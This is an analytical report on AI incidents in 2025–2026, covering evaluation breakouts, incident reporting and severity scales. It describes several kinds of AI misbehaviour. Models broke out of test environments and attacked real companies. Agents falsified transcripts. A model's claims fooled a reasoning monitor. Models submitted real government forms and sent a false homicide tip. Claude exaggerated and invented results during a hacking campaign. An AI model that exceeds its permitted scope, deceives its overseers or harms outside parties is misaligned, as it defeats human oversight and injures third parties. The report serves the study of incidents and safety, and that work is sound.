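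There are good reasons not to set the rating too high. Each model worked alone and kept to the exercise it was given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, cooperated in their hundreds and falsified parts of some transcripts. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The newer models are better, but the problem remains. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are difficult to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

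Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that nothing was real led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI's new response deadlines start when a monitor of this general type raises an alarm, so a similar mistake by a model could also delay the human response.

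### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some risky tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have given a person plenty of time to step in.

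A new tool now watches for a model that probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly gets online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every test begins
- confirm that the task can be solved, since agents tend to look for other routes when it cannot
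- state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access")
- monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes out of scope

Telling a model to stay off the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access, is a small change that removes the ambiguity at the centre of these incidents. A model that has been told it has no access can treat any website it reaches as fake, while one told to stay off the internet has a reason to stop when it finds a website. Checking whether tasks are solvable would also have helped at OpenAI, where the agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved.

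Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found several more misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment. Under this report's definitions, these are hazards, and some may have been near misses.

Anthropic has had less success explaining why the models behaved this way. It suspects that flaws in training contributed, especially tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks taken from real training. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused it here. In September, Anthropic reported that it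 had found no single root cause, and that biased reasoning had not become more common over the course of the training runs it examined.

### The British test, Meta and Google

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its capture-the-flag exercise with Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a standard practice that it has since ended.

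The British case weakens the view that Anthropic merely had a problem with one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* defends that view, arguing that the four incidents were a failure in the "evaluation supply chain" and that the places where companies deliberately remove a model's restraints are poorly controlled. The argument has merit, since all four incidents happened in exercises from the same partner, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the British tests had no misconfigured connection, and roughly a fifth of the runs still went wrong.

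CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three. Counting Meta and Google, models from four of the leading American developers had broken into outside systems during tests within a year.

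### Visa forms and a false tip to the police

The October cases involved almost no hacking. An Anthropic model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the State Department's website. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

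*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model filed incomplete visa applications after its practice environments failed to load. If that is right, the model did much the same as Opus 4.7 had done, using a real system because it could not reach the imitation.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

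Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, also describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

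Anthropic rated all of this as having "minimal real-world impact" and as significantly less severe than the summer's break-ins. The White House's AI task force described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and demanded that AI companies report such incidents immediately. Both descriptions are defensible. An unprocessed form does the department very little harm. A false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, though this one was harmless, presumably because it was vague and anonymous. The harm also depends on volume. Twenty bad forms are a nuisance, but the same fault in a widely used product could send an office more forms than it can handle.

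The dates are more troubling than the forms because the model sent 19 of the 20 applications in August, after Anthropic had begun tightening its cybersecurity tests. Those changes evidently did not cover what this model was doing. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). IANS describes the change more narrowly, as a restriction on some types of access during testing.

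### Who found the incidents

The table includes the Hugging Face attack for comparison. It leaves out the Meta and Google cases.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic | August |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | By early August | UK AI Security Institute | Reported 4 August |
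| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | Late September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | By 13 July |

Anthropic found five of the six Claude cases itself, all after the event, and outside testers found the other. Only Hugging Face, which faced hundreds of agents at once, caught an intruder on its own systems. A single model that takes some credentials and leaves is much easier to miss, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

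The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed its attack, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face noticed an intruder. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, Anthropic might never have examined its records from April. A developer with no incidents to report may have run safer tests, or it may not have checked its transcripts.

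Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered many tests unrelated to hacking, and the company reported on 9 September that nothing else was as severe. The visa applications came to light later that month. They may have been outside the search or below its threshold for severity.

### The record of voluntary disclosure

Anthropic acted quickly in July. It notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, a period that included a weekend, and published an account three days after that. It was slower in the autumn, despite its experience in July. It found the misuse of government websites in late September but did not tell the State Department until 8 October, at least eight days later.

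Anthropic has been unusually candid about its models. It retracted its more flattering explanation, published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, and reported that one of its monitors would have been fooled. It also signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave its investigators.

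People tend to remember the first account of an incident, which is written by the company involved. In July, Anthropic listed four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Its own later analysis weakened two of these claims, that the failure was mainly operational and that the newest model had stopped on its own. There is no sign that Anthropic knew this at the time, and waiting six weeks for a better explanation would have left the affected companies and the public uninformed. Because a fast report will get some things wrong, it is safer to give the facts first and leave the diagnosis for later.

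Anthropic also decided which records to search, how severe a case had to be to count, and when to publish. It now plans to report regularly on its models' behaviour under set criteria for what it discloses and when. It will write those criteria itself, though mandatory near-miss reporting would reduce that freedom. In October it withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, and a mandatory scheme might well allow them. As a result, however, the public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official and about the false tip from the Philadelphia police.

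## Deliberate attacks, unexplained outages and whether AI was the cause

When a model escaped from a test, its developer could see from the records what the model had done. In other incidents, investigators must first establish whether and how an AI system was involved. When Anthropic investigated an espionage campaign in 2025, it knew from the start that its own model was doing much of the hacking, but it had to find out who was directing the model. Many people suspected AI during a run of outages in November 2026, but for most of those outages nobody has produced evidence that AI was involved.

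### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company concluded with high confidence that the users were hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. They had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, gives the fullest account.

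Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. They made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. They also falsely told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing.

The 80–90% figure depends a lot on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude's share of the working time in that stage was between about 86% and 99%, but its share of the decisions to go ahead with an attack was close to zero. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

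Outsiders have little evidence to test the estimate against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own systems. It inferred the level of autonomy from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue more generally in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that when incident records stay inside a developer, nobody else can analyse them or hold the company to account. The request rates make it plausible that Claude did most of the work, but readers cannot verify a precise share.

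The incident counts as misuse whether Claude did half of the work or nine tenths, because people deliberately used it to break into organisations. Claude's share of the work matters more for forecasting how many more attacks a small group of hackers could now run.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It does not say when the campaign began, so readers cannot calculate how long the hackers went unnoticed. In the ten days after detection, the company closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It later improved its automated detection of hacking.

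Closing the accounts stopped the hackers from using Claude through them, but it could not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed lasting access to other teams. Only the affected operators could end that access, so notifying them was probably the most important part of the response. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether all 30 targets were notified.

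### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic published a broader account, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it, tags that publication with 37 of the codes Anthropic gives to the actors it tracks, and the 2025 report with one. The later publication covers many cases, and Anthropic had expanded its detection in the meantime, so the increase does not show that misuse grew 37-fold. The count does give some idea of the workload, since one team spending ten days on each actor, as Anthropic did in 2025, would need about a year to get through all 37.

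Google said in November 2026 that criminals and other hackers were moving beyond simple prompts and using AI agents to study security patches, work out which flaws the patches fixed, and attack systems that still had those flaws. A published patch therefore puts pressure on everyone who has not yet installed it, and that pressure may help explain at least one of that month's outages.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

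Within a week, computer failures interrupted email around the world, stopped flights across the United States, delayed bank payments and disrupted a classified government network. Downdetector, which collects outage reports from the public, logged 6.4 million in the United States, according to Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026).

Microsoft 365 failed first. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the outage to 11 November, while *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's list of the official explanations, dates it to the 12th. Microsoft blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which it later traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

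The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has given the most detailed explanation. Its technical trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, and it halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, even though a fault in a fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. The router then flooded the network with messages, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights.

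MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) also reports that L3Harris, the contractor, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's explanation as the "preliminary root cause". Neither explanation involves AI.

On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase blamed payment delays, which also affected other banks' customers, on a software bug in its on-site hardware systems. On 17 November, Apple said that an internal update had taken down several of its services, including the App Store. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, had trouble with its internal classified network. The NSA called this "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance"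 and said that its critical work continued. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another country had caused any of the outages, and that the failures had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also said there was no indication of an attack (Gatz, 2026, *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*). A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system that month, but nobody has publicly connected it to the outages or to AI.

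### The link through hurried patching

In October 2026, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and security officials urged organisations to update it quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. The NSA had described the work as scheduled maintenance without giving the reason for it. The two explanations are compatible, since scheduled maintenance can include installing a patch.

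Some people gave the same explanation for recent banking failures. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed them on rapid security patching prompted by AI. The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same, and a congressional official told the paper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. Warner also blamed rushed patching.

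These people have good access to information, but they spoke mostly in general terms. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug and did not publicly connect it to a patch. Hochstein went through the outages one at a time and found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching only for the NSA. Gioino adds that Downdetector's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" in the timing, and that outages had been declining.

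Some public coverage made stronger claims. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, presented AI as the cause of the outages, but the article, a summary of the Washington Sun's report, explains that they came from updates meant to keep out AI-assisted attackers. Forlini (2026) was more careful in *'A failure of implementation'*, writing that IT teams were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found and that some of the fixes caused failures.

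The indirect link is therefore well supported for the NSA and plausible for some banks, but nobody has shown it for Microsoft or Apple. In its denial, Microsoft ruled out an AI system as the cause of the failure but did not explain what the summer's network fix was for. If the fix closed a flaw that AI had found, the indirect link would be well supported for Microsoft too.

### Four roles AI can play

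An AI system is the direct cause of an event when its own actions do the harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is a contributing factor when its actions combine with other failures, for example if an AI tool writes a faulty patch and an engineer installs it untested. It is an attacker's tool when a person deliberately uses it to cause harm. It is a background condition when it changes the circumstances in which people act but takes no part in the failure.

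Existing definitions separate these roles differently. The OECD's definition is among the widest because it covers harm that AI leads to "directly or indirectly", and the EU's law uses the same wording. The AI Incident Database's editors also ask whether much the same would have happened without AI. Sidhu and colleagues describe two further schemes. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, sorts cases by who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy classifies technical causes and marks each label "known" or "potential" to show how sure the person classifying the case is.

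| Event | AI's role on the public evidence | OECD: "directly or indirectly" | AI Incident Database: much the same without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attacker's tool | Incident, at least where the hackers got in | No, so editors would include it |
| NSA | Background condition | Arguable | Arguable, but probably excluded |
| JPMorgan Chase | None shown; background condition if a rushed patch was responsible | Not on present evidence | Excluded on present evidence |
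| Microsoft 365 | None shown; the company denies a direct role | Not on present evidence | Excluded on present evidence |
| Apple | None shown | Not on present evidence | Excluded on present evidence |
| FAA | None | Not an incident | Excluded |

The espionage campaign passes both tests fairly easily. State hackers broke into companies long before Claude existed, but without it this group would have needed many more people or much more time. MIT's first question is hard to answer here, because people made the decisions and Claude did most of the work. The question about intention is more useful, since the hackers clearly acted on purpose.

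Ezell and colleagues look more closely at the agent, dividing the causes of an incident into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (its task, tools and information) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). They stress that "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. In the espionage campaign, the false cover story was a contextual factor, and Claude's failure to recognise the purpose of the work was an error of understanding. A plausible system factor is that the safeguards did not connect a series of small tasks that each looked legitimate. These causes call for different remedies, such as verifying users' claims to be security testers, training the model to be more suspicious, or monitoring whole sequences of requests.

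The NSA's outage is much harder to classify. Read literally, the OECD's definition covers it if the government network counts as critical infrastructure, because the use of an AI system led indirectly to the network's disruption. But between the use of AI and the outage, people reported the flaws, wrote the patch and decided when and how the agency would install it. The definition doesn't specify how many such steps can intervene before the harm no longer counts as indirectly caused by AI.

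Asking what would have happened without AI doesn't settle whether AI was the cause either, because the answer depends on whether one is explaining why the NSA patched PHP at all or why it did so in a hurry. The flaws were already in PHP, and a human researcher might eventually have found them, so the NSA would then have had to install a similar patch. But AI finds flaws faster than people do, which may have left the agency less time to test the patch.

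It is better not to count the NSA's outage as an AI incident. The label is most useful when it identifies somebody who can change, restrict or switch off an AI system, and none of those steps would have kept the network running. The AI found a real flaw, as its users wanted. The remedy is to test patches better and replace fragile systems. If databases included every failure with this kind of link to AI, they would fill up with ordinary maintenance errors.

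It may still be worth recording the link separately, labelled "potential" where nobody has confirmed it. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects AI to keep finding serious flaws while businesses struggle to upgrade ageing systems. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If both are right, outages like the NSA's will become more common, and a database that recorded only direct causes would miss the trend.

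### Tracing an event to an AI system

Attribution means establishing which AI system, and which developer or user, caused an event. In 2025, Anthropic started with the model and the accounts and from there identified the victims and the people responsible. An affected operator usually has to start with traces on its own machines and work back to the model and the accounts. Hugging Face, for example, could not name the model that had attacked it when it first disclosed the attack.

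The most useful evidence is the agent's activity log, a record of everything that went into and came out of the system. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the agent's instructions, the outside information it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with timestamps and anonymised user and session codes. An incident report should identify the exact model version and the tools it could use. Investigators of a severe case may also need access to the same version to rerun the event, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos 5.

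EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant, shows the limits of investigating an incident without such records. Researchers discovered in 2025 that a malicious email could make Copilot disclose confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Using only public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first fault calls for better separation of trusted and untrusted text, while the second lies in the model's behaviour.

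Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Thirty days would have been enough for an inquiry like the one into the espionage campaign, which took ten days after Anthropic noticed something, but not if a customer's agent broke into a company and went unnoticed for seven months, as an early version of Opus 4.6 did during a test. Longer storage makes such inquiries possible but exposes more of what ordinary users have written, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer mainly where agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

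A developer's log helps a victim only if somebody can match it to the event. An agent identifier, a code that accompanies an agent's actions and shows who is responsible for it, would make this much easier. If the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer had carried one, the maintainer could have reported the agent to whoever ran it. Identifiers will help less with deliberate attacks, because attackers have good reason to remove or forge them. To trace those attacks, investigators need to compare times, accounts and network addresses with the developer's records, which requires the developer's cooperation.

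Sometimes no developer has any records of an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the developer of an open-weight model has trouble observing incidents when other people run it, and argue that reporting should therefore involve the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents. They cite work from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers showed that open-weight models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Investigators of such a worm might have only the infected machines to work from.

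Even a cooperative developer with complete logs may not know why a model misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, had together caused the problem. A model's written reasoning can help, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

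For an outage, the equivalent evidence is the record of changes to the failed system: what engineers installed, who or what wrote it, which flaw it fixed and who approved the timing. Sidhu and colleagues include approvals and design changes in the evidence that monitoring should preserve. If JPMorgan Chase and Apple published those details, outsiders could quickly determine whether AI-driven patching contributed.

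### Acting before the cause is known

Responders usually have to act long before anyone can answer these questions. Their first task is to stop further harm, and the next is to restore service as soon as it is safe. The FAA followed this order. It grounded flights because controllers could not rely on their radar and communications, and it did not need to know whether a hacker, an AI agent or a router was the cause to make that decision. Technicians then put temporary measures in place, and the detailed explanation came 18 days later.

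Restoring systems quickly is riskier when an intruder may still be active. Responders need to cut off the intruder's access and replace stolen credentials first. OpenAI's early restart of its tests in July shows the danger of moving too fast. If an AI agent might have caused an outage by accident, the deployer should also suspend the agent's permissions until someone has checked its log, even if people have to do its work by hand for a while.

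Restoring a service quickly can also destroy evidence. Rebuilding a machine may erase the only record of what happened on it, and a developer may replace a model with a newer version. Responders can avoid most of this loss by copying logs and disk contents before they rebuild, recording the model version and configuration, and immediately asking the developer to suspend routine deletion. Some have proposed a legal duty to preserve such data, which would make the last step depend less on the developer's goodwill. If lives depend on the service, though, restoring it should come first, even if some evidence is lost.

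Anthropic faced a related choice in 2025. Closing an account protects the hackers' targets but warns the hackers, who may switch to accounts that investigators have not found. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and continued its inquiry. That seems right when the hackers are still breaking into other organisations, although Anthropic may have lost some information about them as a result.

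Early public statements need similar care, because officials are under pressure to rule out the most alarming explanation. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he could say with "98 percent certainty" that the outages were not a cyberattack. He acknowledged some doubt but gave no basis for the number. Rubio's "zero evidence" accurately described what the government had found, but listeners could easily take it as proof that no attack had occurred. The FAA was more careful in its first statement, where it described the communication problems, said technicians were investigating and promised updates.

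Corrections should be as easy to find as the original claim. In a disclosure meant to show how fast AI could attack, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the espionage campaign. This overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. The next day, Anthropic changed the claim to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", and added a dated note to the same page giving both versions.

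## Severity scales applied to the same incidents

A severity scale assigns an incident a level, so that people can compare it with others and decide how fast to respond and whom to tell. Several scales now exist for AI incidents, but they often rate the same event differently because they measure different things. Anthropic and the White House disagreed about the visa applications for much the same reason, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House what the model had been able to do.

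### How a severity scale works

The designers of a scale choose which harms to count. If they count only deaths and property damage, the theft of medical records will score very low. They also decide whether to rate the harm that happened or the harm that could have happened. An exposed database from which nobody has stolen data scores close to zero for actual harm but may score very high for potential harm.

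Severity levels can take spread and reversibility into account, so that widespread or permanent harm automatically ranks higher, or assessors can consider these factors separately. Considering them separately makes it possible to alert other countries to a fault without claiming that it has already done severe damage.

Finally, someone has to assign the severity level. A developer knows the most about its model but has an interest in a low rating. A regulator is more neutral but often has less information, and a public database relies mostly on press reports.

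### The AI Incident Tracker

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the harm in each incident in the AI Incident Database on five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. It has 13 categories of harm, ten of which come from CSET's taxonomy: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

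Each incident gets a level of actual harm in every category. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the same level is not meant to be equivalent across categories, so a "severe" privacy breach may be better or worse than a "severe" financial loss. Treating an incident's highest level as its overall severity therefore requires a comparison that Mylius deliberately avoided when building the tool.

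A language model rates the harms. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. In a second request, the model rated each harm using only the structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors. The tool also stored a short reason for each decision, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

Mylius's spot checks suggested that the tool's ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, most often in categories that depend on wording rather than numbers. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It has not yet published the study, so it is unclear how closely two experts agree. A one-point error matters most between levels 3 and 4, because some proposed rules would trigger alerts to other governments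 at level 4.

Even perfect ratings would be limited by the gaps in the reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the database's record of self-driving car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. They used each source separately to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because the suspension was news.

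### Rating a trend instead of an event

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) classifies how a type of harm is changing and does not rate single incidents. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods, and divides the harm by the exposure for each period to get the harm per exposure.

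| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |

If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable". This happens, for example, when experts' plausible estimates span more than a hundredfold range.

The paper's main example concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per exposure therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while total harm rose by about two thirds. The paper calls this trend "mitigating", which could easily mislead a reader who had not seen the totals.

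The estimate also depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of poor responses from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and applied it to every chatbot. The fall in harm per exposure comes entirely from OpenAI's account of its own improvement. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6%, "unclassifiable" at 31.6% and "escalating" at 9.8%, which is a weak basis for relaxing a safeguard.

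The method works worst for deliberate attacks. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how often they try and failed attempts rarely become public. It would not help decide how seriously to take the 2025 espionage campaign, but it could help a regulator judge whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous or are only being used more.

### When to alert other countries

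*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full rules behind the ten test cases introduced earlier. Assessors work in order through eight criteria, which were narrowed down from 27 possible factors. Each incident ends in one of three outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers help; or "discard", which means no international action.

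| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | If clearly not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, such as defence? | No exclusions proposed, so continue |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | If yes, escalate |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with a recent incident? | If yes, rate the incidents together |
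| 5. Harm | Has any category of harm reached level 4 or 5? | If yes, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has it harmed two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If yes, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Could it have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect others? | If yes to both, alert; otherwise discard |

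The immediate triggers are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) when nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of confirmed ability to correct or stop its system. They apply before any harm has occurred. A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but will probably never see what the thief does with them, so waiting for proof of harm would usually mean acting too late.

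The fourth criterion lets small incidents add up. Two incidents count as related if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical component, within 60 days and share a type of deployment or group of users, or within 90 days and share a model behaviour. These windows look too short. Claude broke into outside systems in January and again in April or later, in exercises from the same supplier. A 30-day window would not link these incidents by their shared supplier, and a 90-day window might not link them by their shared behaviour. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with a Russian influence campaign, where the chain of related incidents breaks if one occurs too late.

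The scale measures irreversibility as *D*, the fraction of the change that nobody can undo. The damage is *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting back to a working state. Suppose an intruder reaches 10,000 patient records, permanent exposure would cost each patient €100, and rebuilding the system costs €300,000. The damage is €1.3 million if the intruder copied every record (*D* = 1) and €300,000 if the intruder copied none (*D* = 0).

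On the first day, nobody may know which is true. Gomez and colleagues therefore want assessors to start with the highest value of *D* that fits the evidence and lower it later. They draw on an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent, keeping options open until better information arrives is worth some sacrifice. This approach will produce some false alarms, which could make other governments slower to respond to the next alert.

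### What the stress tests found

Five of the ten test cases led to escalation. They were the 2025 espionage campaign, the sexualised images made with Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian military intelligence influence campaign, and a related effort to plant disinformation where AI companies would collect it as training data. The exposed Moltbook database and the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer led to alerts.

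The assessors discarded the other three cases. In the first, Indian police had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If a model had given expert help, the case would have escalated immediately. In the second case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting in Canada. The assessors treated ChatGPT as a possible source of warning, not a cause.

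The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets. The assessors discarded it because it was military, which is odd because the second criterion excludes no fields. They estimated that they would otherwise have rated it level 5, the highest in the set, and suggested referring such cases to another body.

The criteria worked best for separate events with a clear cause. The near-miss criterion also caught the Moltbook case, where the actual harm was only level 2 or 3 because security researchers found the problem first. But ten cases that the designers chose and rated themselves are a limited test, and their ratings are not always consistent. They give the Grok images a combined level of 3 in one place and 4 to 5 in another. They rate psychological harm at level 4 in their results table but write elsewhere that it never reached level 4 in any category. Both cases escalate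 anyway because the harm crossed borders, but officials with less time and less knowledge of the criteria will probably disagree more often.

The sixth criterion has a larger flaw, which is that it requires escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however minor the harm. The hypothetical booking agent that deleted dental appointments in eleven countries would qualify, although the practices recovered within two days. Many popular AI products have users in dozens of countries, so applying the criterion literally would send many minor faults to international bodies. Requiring a severity of at least level 3 would exclude most of them.

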